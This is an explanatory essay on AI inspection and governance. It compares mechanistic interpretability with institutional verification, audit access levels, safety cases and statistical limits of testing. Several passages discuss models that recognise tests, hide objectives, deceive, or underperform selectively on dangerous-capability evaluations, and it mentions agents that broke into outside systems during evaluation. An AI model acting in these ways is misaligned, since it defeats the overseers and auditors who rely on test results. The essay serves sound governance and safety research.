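# Can advanced AI remain inspectable and governable? Full understanding and institutional verification compared

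## What it means to inspect and govern an AI system

Inspecting an AI system means gathering evidence about what it does, how it arrives at its outputs, and how its owner has used it. Governing it means acting on such evidence. An aviation authority does both when it examines an aircraft and then clears or grounds it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

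People disagree about how deep inspection of an AI system must go. Some ask for full understanding, meaning that people can explain from the system's internal workings why it does what it does across the situations that matter. Others ask for institutional verification, in which independent bodies check stated claims about the system, whether or not anyone can explain its workings. These bodies need access and the power to act. The disagreement stems from how companies make these systems.

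### How a model is made

Programmers write most software as explicit instructions, so if a payroll program pays someone twice, an inspector can read the lines responsible. A large AI model is instead a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers, whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Programmers don't write these weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. During pre-training, the developer runs text through the network, has it predict the next fragment, and compares the prediction with what came next. A training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

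The resulting network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer therefore adjusts the same weights further, using curated examples and rewards for answers that human raters prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. The developer then builds a system around the finished model, with standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and tools for searching the web or running code.

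A developer may train a model towards a written rule such as "refuse to help with burglary", but the weights end up encoding whatever earned reward or reduced error. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Developers discover these behaviours after training, and can be surprised by them. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, and so would probably misclassify a picture of a spoon with no sauce.

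### Four things to inspect

An inspector can look first at the internals, which are the weights and the intermediate values (activations) that the network computes for a given input. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour in terms of these computations. OpenAI researchers succeeded at this on a very small scale. They trained networks in which most weights were zero, and had them close a string of computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a handful of parts that did the job. These parts still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they removed the parts' few connections. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports that keeping such networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and commercial models have billions.

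A model's behaviour is easier to inspect than its internal workings. In a behavioural evaluation, the inspector chooses inputs or tasks and records what the model does, without needing a theory of how the model works. The record covers only the inputs tried. A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests based only on outputs.

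An inspection also needs to cover how the model is deployed. The same weights can run a homework helper or an agent with access to a company's bank account. The provider can also change the weights, filters or instructions after the test, so an accurate test report may describe a system that is no longer on sale. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not use public documentation and ordinary access to confirm that the model under evaluation was the one customers received.

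The last level is the organisation, including who decides on a release, how the company guards the weights against theft, and whether safety staff can stop a launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for auditing frontier developers (companies that train models near the limit of current capability) as whole organisations. They warn against drawing a conclusion about overall risk from one component examined alone, which they call "abstraction error". A model that a company uses only in-house can still cause harm that no test of the public product would reveal. Evidence at this level comes in traditional forms, such as board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with staff.

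### From evaluation to liability

Several words for checking have different meanings. Suppose, for example, that a company states that its coding model refuses 99% of requests for malicious software.

An evaluation measures something, here the share of such requests that the model refuses in a trial. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. To verify the company's figure, someone must establish that the trial took place as described, on the right model, with a fair sample of requests. In an audit, an outside party verifies an organisation's claims and also judges its systems and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues insist on that judgement because a company could otherwise pass easily by claiming almost nothing. They grade audits by AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

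Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a product meets stated requirements and may be used. An auditor's opinion can inform that decision but does not carry the same power. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one has caused or is legally responsible for. It takes effect after the harm occurs, although the prospect of paying may change conduct beforehand. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of hazardous industries already use the term. A safety case may draw on both evaluations and audits.

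### Levels of access

What an inspector can establish depends heavily on what the company hands over.

| Access | What the inspector has | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Tests of behaviour on chosen inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next words | A wider choice of automated attacks |
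| White-box | All weights and activations | Stronger attacks, further training, study of the mechanism |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training methods, the company's own test results | Scrutiny of development, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other levels. The term comes from the literature on AI audits, where *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for examining more than outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and anyone can easily repeat the queries. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice, which looks too strong now that models can sometimes recognise a test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous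 Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that the safeguards on a public product can mask what the underlying model can do.

The terms for levels of access are not settled. Brundage and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that such access typically leaves it out. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for a business that runs another company's model and has the logs, instructions and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from a report that an audit had "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the auditors had.

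### How the dispute arose

In the 2000s, before today's language models, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys wrote about computer simulations whose calculations are too long for a person to follow. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its results deserve belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all because of human limits. Opacity in this sense depends on the person's knowledge as well as the process, so better tools can reduce some of it. Humphreys's simulations were less opaque than a language model, because scientists wrote the equations of a weather simulation, whereas nobody wrote the rules in a network's weights.

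In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton pointed out that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several things. They might mean that a person could step through the whole calculation, that each part of the model had a meaning, or that people understood the training procedure. Or they might mean that the model came with an explanation produced afterwards, such as a sentence of text or a highlighted region of an image. Such an explanation can be useful and still misdescribe how the model works. In 2018 Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the outset instead of black boxes with explanations added.

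Researchers in mechanistic interpretability took up the more ambitious aim of fully understanding large networks that nobody had designed to be readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this work as a search for the one true algorithm inside a network, and reports considerable doubt that the search can succeed. Some researchers have since turned to explanations that serve a particular purpose, even if they are incomplete.

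### Three positions

The demand for understanding appears in official and scientific writing, usually in a milder form than full understanding. Shen, who opposes it, quotes the US standards agency NIST as saying that explainability is necessary to determine that an AI system is trustworthy, and a journal editorial that calls opening up algorithms "a necessary first step". The reasoning behind the demand is sound up to a point. Testing provides evidence about the inputs that someone tried, while knowledge of the mechanism supports predictions about the rest. But nobody can yet explain a frontier model in this way, and OpenAI writes of a long path from its small networks to fully understanding the most powerful ones. Taken strictly, then, the demand forbids the use of every leading model for any purpose to which it applies, which some of its supporters would accept.

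Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) defend institutional verification in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They point out that society licenses surgeons without understanding how their brains work, relying on examinations, monitoring of outcomes, malpractice law and the power to withdraw the licence. They would permit an AI system for one use at a time, and only if that use has a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, an accountable party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Each requirement is scored as present or absent, and a use fails if any is absent, so excellent test results cannot make up for a missing route of appeal. They judge uses separately because AI ability varies sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on one complex managerial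 problem. Evidence from a system's internals is one of four kinds of evidence in their scheme. They concede that a model that detects tests can compromise the checks.

A third view is that the evidence needed depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to bound its bias. But these tests cannot verify a claim of absence, such as a company's claim that its model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during evaluation produces the same test results as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that an inspector then needs evidence from the model's internals, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it alone. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise describes making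 credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

This third position agrees with the first about a narrow class of claims and with the second about the rest. Much therefore depends on how often a decision to deploy rests on an absence claim, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A company might instead show that the model could do little damage even with a hidden objective, because it lacks the necessary tools or permissions. That argument gets harder to make as companies give models more to do.

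As of late 2026, AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, work for hours unattended. Models also write much of the code at the companies that build them. A person who reviews the finished product sees few of the steps behind it. Seth and Sankarapu note that small errors compound over long tasks, that tools widen the range of possible actions, and that when several agents work together, it is hard to tell which one caused an outcome. These concerns stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when agents under evaluation broke into the systems of outside organisations.

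### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can expose a double standard, such as a demand for explanation that nobody makes of surgeons, or show that two people mean different things by "trust", but it cannot establish how often inspectors miss a fault. Mathematics gives the firmest results, though they are often the narrowest. A proof that no test can settle a certain question holds for every system that meets the proof's assumptions, but it is hard to tell whether a real model meets them in a particular use.

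Experiments can measure how well inspection works. Researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and count how many teams find it, or randomly assign auditors to different working arrangements and compare their reports. They can tell good inspection from bad because they know the right answer in the first case and have a comparison group in the second. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own during training, and auditors in one industry may not behave like those in another.

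Only the long record of aviation, financial audit and liability shows how inspection holds up over decades, including under commercial pressure and fraud. The analogy to AI is imperfect because AI systems change faster than aircraft designs and may behave differently when they are being inspected. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 are more direct evidence, but they are few, much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies involved, and nobody has counted how often the same safeguards worked.

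The new inspection laws don't establish that anyone can carry out the inspections they require. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access implicit in seven laws and guidelines with the access that independent evaluators could routinely get. For each of the seven, the evaluators' access was insufficient for at least one claim. They based that judgement on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, so newer arrangements could change it.

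## Philosophical arguments: does justified trust require understanding?

Trust in an AI system is justified when people have good reason to expect that it will do a given job acceptably. Shen defines the job with a "trust contract" that specifies the tasks, the range of inputs and the standard of success. Trust is then an estimate, based on the evidence, of how likely the system is to meet the contract. Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence must include an account of how the system works.

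### Medicines without a known mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Opponents of mandatory explanation build an argument on such cases:

1. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs.
2. Their justification came from experience and trials, because they had no sound account of the mechanism.
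3. An AI system can pass trials of the same kind.
4. So people can be justified in relying on an AI system that they cannot explain.

Medical history also shows that a plausible explanation can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more breast tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved this. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

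The comparison with drug trials has limits. A trial supports using a drug only for the condition studied, and testing likewise supports using an AI system only for the tasks tested. The comparison also fits only fields where causal knowledge is incomplete. Structural engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, so they would not be allowed to skip the calculation. A more serious problem is that a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, which makes its results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Drug trials avoid this problem because a drug such as aspirin cannot detect that it is being tested.

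In one much-discussed case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care. They say the mistake would be using its scores for a different decision, and that testing that use would expose the problem. The reply is sound, but it assumes that somebody thinks to run the test, whereas a readable model can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for.

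### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, a general theory of this kind of trust. It holds that people can be justified in believing a system's output because the process behind it is reliable, even if they can't follow the steps. They need evidence of reliability, which the theory calls reliability indicators. A hospital might point to a system's accuracy on past scans or its record at other hospitals. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose giving regulators evidence of this sort in the form of a statistical upper limit on a system's failure rate, calculated without access to its internals.

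Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that good grounds for believing an output do not by themselves make it ethical to use the system. A lender may know that its model predicts defaults well and still owe a rejected applicant a reason, as American credit law requires. The US consumer-finance regulator stated in 2022 that this duty covers black-box algorithms, but later withdrew the guidance (Konrad and colleagues). A lender can often meet such a duty without examining the model's inner workings, for example by rerunning the application with a higher income and telling the applicant whether the answer changes. The duty to give reasons therefore supports requiring some explanation, but much less than full understanding.

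Explanations can also do harm. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) cite research in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. They would keep explainable systems out of high-stakes use until someone has validated the outputs, and would permit validated but opaque systems under outside audits and liability rules. They add that validation must not excuse opacity that a developer could remove at reasonable cost. They leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

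### Is there a double standard?

People are hard to inspect too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which run roughly as follows:

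1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than the people who make similar decisions.
2. If so, it is a mistake to complain that these systems are too opaque.
3. The complaint is therefore a mistake.

Good evidence supports the comparison between language models and people. People often come up with reasons for a decision after making it, and those reasons often don't match the process that led to it. Similarly, Konrad and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that write out their reasoning often failed to mention a hint they had used.

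Hill accepts all this but disputes the inference. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so people know from long experience what decisions they are likely to produce. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. His everyday example is discrimination, where an algorithm may introduce new and hidden forms of prejudice unlike the familiar human ones.

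Hill shows that evidence good enough for a person may be too weak for a machine. But his conclusion that AI must meet a higher standard of *transparency* requires the further premise that looking inside is the best way to get the missing evidence. Wider testing or tighter limits on what the system may do could also supply some of that evidence, at least for dangers that show up in behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

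### Choosing models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions because an explanation added afterwards can misdescribe a black box, and because a readable model often performs about as well. If both claims are true, there is little reason to accept the black box.

The claim about performance is empirical, and evidence from criminal justice gives it some support. Konrad and colleagues cite a study of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. On the data studied, it did no better than a model with two inputs. The Next Web (2020) quotes a researcher who goes further, arguing that in some cases "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy, not worse". Predicting reoffending is a favourable case, however, because a few facts about a person provide most of the available information, so a court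 can follow the advice with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has built a readable model that writes software or holds a conversation as well as a frontier model does. For those abilities, the advice amounts to keeping frontier models out of high-stakes decisions.

Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, agrees with Rudin that explanations of deep networks fail, arguing that nobody can reduce billions of interacting terms to a causal account. Landgrebe proposes combining statistical learning with formal logic, then certifying the result against a specification. Yet one of Landgrebe's examples shows the value of a partial explanation. Researchers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output, and found that a network was recognising horses by notes printed on the photographs. When they moved the notes onto pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses.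 The heatmaps fell far short of full understanding, but they exposed a fault that an accuracy score on similar photographs would miss.

### The open-box fallacy and its scoring rule

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence from a model's internals is useful, but they call making it the decisive condition for use the "open-box fallacy". They argue that others may be able to check an opaque system's outputs, and that a fully explained system may still have nobody monitoring it or answerable for it. They add that knowing the mechanism does not guarantee control, citing a clinical experiment with a 53-point gap between the hazards a model detected internally and those its output reflected.

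*The Checking Problem* (2026), which tested models on office work for regulated firms, authorises uses rather than models because performance is uneven across tasks. One model that anyone can download scored 0.927 for accuracy across all the work but only 0.319 on reconciliation, the task of finding discrepancies in accounts, where the other three models scored above 0.91. A firm that looked only at the overall score would miss this weakness.

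Their standard, Verification Coverage, expresses the all-or-nothing rule for a use *d* as the minimum of its six scores, each 0 or 1:

VCmin(*d*) = min(v₁(*d*), v₂(*d*), …, v₆(*d*))

Suppose an employer in New York City wants to use an AI model to rank job applicants. City law requires a recent bias audit, a public summary of the audit, and notice to candidates. The employer adds some safeguards of its own.

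| Requirement | What the employer has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | The tool ranks applicants for listed posts only | 1 |
| Independent checks | A recent outside bias audit | 1 |
| Monitoring | A monthly review of results by group | 1 |
| Accountable party | A named head of recruitment | 1 |
| Route of appeal | Notice, but no way to contest a ranking | 0 |
| Procedure for withdrawal | No stated trigger for suspending the tool | 0 |

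The minimum is 0, so the employer may not use the tool. An equally weighted average would be 0.67, which looks acceptable. If the employer adds an appeal process, the average rises to 0.83, but the minimum stays at 0 until there is also a withdrawal procedure. Even a minimum of 1 only allows the responsible authority to consider the use.

This rule is stricter than the institutions that inspired it. Konrad and colleagues grade existing safeguards in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each requirement. Every field has at least one low grade. For example, medicine and credit are low on monitoring, and employment is low on withdrawal. If "low" counts as absent, none of the five fields meets the rule, although a careful operator could add what the rules of its field leave out. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are illustrative,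 but they still weaken the appeal to history. Societies have relied on opaque expertise with incomplete safeguards, and this is not evidence that the complete set would be enough for AI. The case for all six requirements has to rest on the separate argument that each covers a failure the others miss.

### Two models with the same test record

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural evidence cannot prove absence claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective and a model without one would leave the same test record, that record is no reason to believe in one rather than the other. The argument is valid, but its force depends on how well the model conceals its objective. Suppose that a model with a hidden objective revealed it in 1% of tests, independently each time. It would pass 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean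 record would cut the odds of a hidden objective about twentyfold. If the model never revealed its objective, the same record would leave the odds unchanged.

Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on how well models recognise tests, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. It is also doubtful that the tests are independent, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise 300 more of the same type.

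Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile assurance may still be true. They sort claims as follows:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence sufficient? | Is evidence from internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or lack of robustness stays within a bound | Yes | No |
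| The model has a capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The table does not cover claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, though many safety decisions depend on such claims. A good test record can mislead here too. Konrad and colleagues cite work showing that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities.

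Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the shortfall between the access evaluators can routinely get and the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts. They measure it on a five-level scale, from behaviour alone to verification by the state. They mark the gap amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would require access that evaluators do not have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme does best of the seven main cases because it is largely limited to measurable claims about bias and robustness.

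Seth and Sankarapu give a red mark to California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, although by their account it accepts behavioural tests and documents. They argue that such evidence could not show the absence of hidden objectives, which they think the law implicitly requires when it demands a report on catastrophic risk. This is a weakness in their method, because the mark depends on how they interpret the law. Someone who reads it as a duty to assess and report would see a much smaller gap between what it requires and what the evidence can show. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that legislators may have chosen to regulate procedures because proof was out of reach.

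They also do not claim that interpretability can fill the gap today. Models store overlapping concepts in the same neurons, so an inspector may detect a pattern that plays no part in the behaviour. A company could also train a model so that its internals look right, and the problem of identical records would then recur there. They propose a voluntary pilot with three lines of evidence. An inspector would train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations, alter internal values to see whether behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. Agreement between the three would count for more than any one result.

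Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale alterations are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full procedure is not feasible above 405 billion. Their worked example, whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, is also easier than the problem that motivates it, because an inspector can at least check refusals against a set of requests. If the pilot fails, they think governments should narrow the claims that companies must prove. They would substantially revise their position if evaluators began to routinely detect hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

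### Where the two papers agree and part

| Question | Konrad and colleagues | Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|---|
| Are behavioural tests enough to rule out a hidden objective? | No; inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect one | No |
| Can interpretability decide alone whether to deploy? | No, because it does not supply monitoring, accountability or appeal | No, because it is too immature |
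| What does the inspector judge? | One use of a model | One claim about a model |
| When is evidence from internals necessary? | Where it is the only reliable signal | For claims that hidden objectives or deception are absent |
| What if no adequate check exists? | No autonomous use in high-stakes settings | Governments should ask for narrower claims |

The papers agree more than their titles suggest, but they still differ because none of the six requirements in Konrad and colleagues' scoring rule calls for evidence from a model's internals. A model with a well-concealed objective could therefore score 1 on all six, unless the assessor treats internal evidence as part of an adequate independent check. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal evidence is sometimes necessary, but their rule doesn't require it. Seth and Sankarapu leave out recourse for the people affected, since proof that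 a model had no hidden objective would not give a rejected job applicant anyone to appeal to.

An authority could combine the two approaches by demanding internal evidence only where the safety of a use depends on a claim that something is absent. That would settle most of the disagreement in principle, but the authority would have to refuse some uses while the internal evidence is unavailable.

### Where the surgeon analogy fails

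Konrad and colleagues use their surgeon analogy to compare institutions rather than minds. But medical boards license surgeons and aviation authorities license pilots using procedures that rely on facts about people, and those facts do not carry over to AI models.

One of these is shared human nature. An examination can't rule out that a surgeon secretly wants to harm patients, but a medical board can accept this risk because long experience with people has shown that such surgeons are rare. When a test can't detect harmful intent, we have to rely on how likely that intent was before the test, and nobody knows how likely it is for a new kind of model. This is the strongest reason to ask for more evidence about a model than about a surgeon.

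A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, and a colleague who gives a second opinion brings a different mind to the case. Copies of a model share the same weights, so one fault can appear in thousands of hospitals on the same day, and a second copy is likely to repeat it. Copying helps inspectors too. Shen points out that a model with its random settings fixed always gives the same output for the same input. An inspector can rerun a case thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a surgeon.

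A surgeon's skill changes slowly, so last year's examination is still a fair guide to it, but a provider can replace an AI model overnight. A licence for an AI use would therefore have to name a version and lapse when the provider makes a material change. Monitoring after release can catch some of the resulting failures, but only once they have begun.

Fear of punishment also works differently for AI than for surgeons. The threat of a malpractice suit falls directly on the surgeon. Shen treats an AI model as a tool without moral agency, and on that view the threat has to fall on the company instead. A company that fears being sued has a reason to look harder for faults, but it still cannot correct a fault that its methods fail to detect.

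### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that people value explanations but will give them up for better results. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants, none of them AI experts. Participants viewed interpretability positively across many applications, regardless of how accurate or autonomous the AI was. They rated it as more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. They nevertheless gave accuracy priority over interpretability.

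Citizens' juries that weighed the same trade-off also placed less value on explanation in healthcare than in other fields. Jurors who favoured explanation said it helps people improve their prospects and makes bias easier to find and correct.

People also demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from AI. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) summarises, argue that this is because people wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers. Zerilli and colleagues likewise suspect that the double standard arises because people overestimate how transparent humans are.

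Such findings can help show which rules the public would accept, but they cannot establish what makes trust justified. Survey respondents who are asked to choose between accuracy and explanation also have to take the accuracy figure as given. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, that figure may not describe how it performs in use.

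## Mathematical limits: what testing and proof can establish

Suppose an inspector gives a model 300 tasks and it fails none of them. The model may still be faulty, because a model that fails one task in a thousand on average has about a 74% chance of passing all 300. The inspector can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible given this result.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on one task. If the tasks are independent, the model passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left then satisfies

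(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. After 30,000, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly 100 failures a day.

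The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that one result does not affect another, that the inspector notices every failure, and that nobody restarts the tests after a bad result. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a series. If its developer repeats the series after each failure, with repairs that fix nothing, the model has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

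Developers find failures, fix them and test again, so they need a different bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. It builds on a method from the 1950s for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a new species. If 20 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next test is about 20 in 10,000.

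Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of coding agents at work, it was tighter than the older method's bound after correction for repeated checks. Its basic version still requires test tasks drawn from real use, and someone must decide when two failures count as the same kind.

### One failure per billion hours

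Aviation's target for the most serious failures is less than one per billion hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the rule of three implies that a system must run for about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. That would take about 342,000 years with one unit, or 342 years with a thousand units running at once.

Two papers made this point in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy of a system that just met this target would run for 1,141,550 years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

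Repairing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, but on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. Extending the trend, they found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

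Engineers have also tried having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. The versions do not fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates understates the risk. If each fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second, multiplying gives about a 1 in 100 million chance that two fail together within an hour. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. The same caution applies when a company uses one AI model to check another. Models trained on similar text may well miss the same problems, so if each misses 1%, both may miss more than the 1 in 10,000 that independence predicts.

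AI developers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993, since they can run thousands of copies of a model faster than real time. Butler and Finelli showed that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. But they added that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and said that the main doubt could now be whether the test equipment and the judge of the results are trustworthy. If a judge overlooks half of a model's failures, the upper bound on its failure rate doubles.

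Few uses of AI need a failure rate of one in a billion, and the limits depend on the system. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit for all software. Designers can also build a system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms.

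### What prior knowledge adds

Engineers may already know a lot about a design, and this knowledge is evidence alongside test results. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate how much it can add. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure, so reaching even odds on a billion hours requires first watching it run for a billion.

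Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only if it already supports most of the claim. In one of their examples, the observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. To reach 50% after a test with no failures, the observer must already have been about 46% confident, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

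In ordinary engineering, physics can justify conclusions about untested cases. If a bridge has carried 40 tonnes, engineers have good reason to trust it with 20, because strain rises smoothly with load. Software usually has no comparable measure of stress, and a small change in the input can produce a completely different result. Language models can be just as sensitive. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20%.

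Past successes with the same development method are also evidence, but weak evidence. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with nothing else known, the chance that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini. Ten successes give about 92%. Even that figure holds only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models with abilities that the last one lacked.

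### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. To see what evaluation awareness does to the bound, suppose that a model recognises a test with probability *d* and then behaves well. Otherwise it fails with probability *p*, as in real use, and it never mistakes real use for a test. Each test now reveals a failure with probability *p*(1 − *d*) instead of *p*. Putting this into the rule of three gives

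*p* ≈ 3/(*n*(1 − *d*))

| Chance of recognising a test (*d*) | Upper bound on the failure rate after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | No bound |

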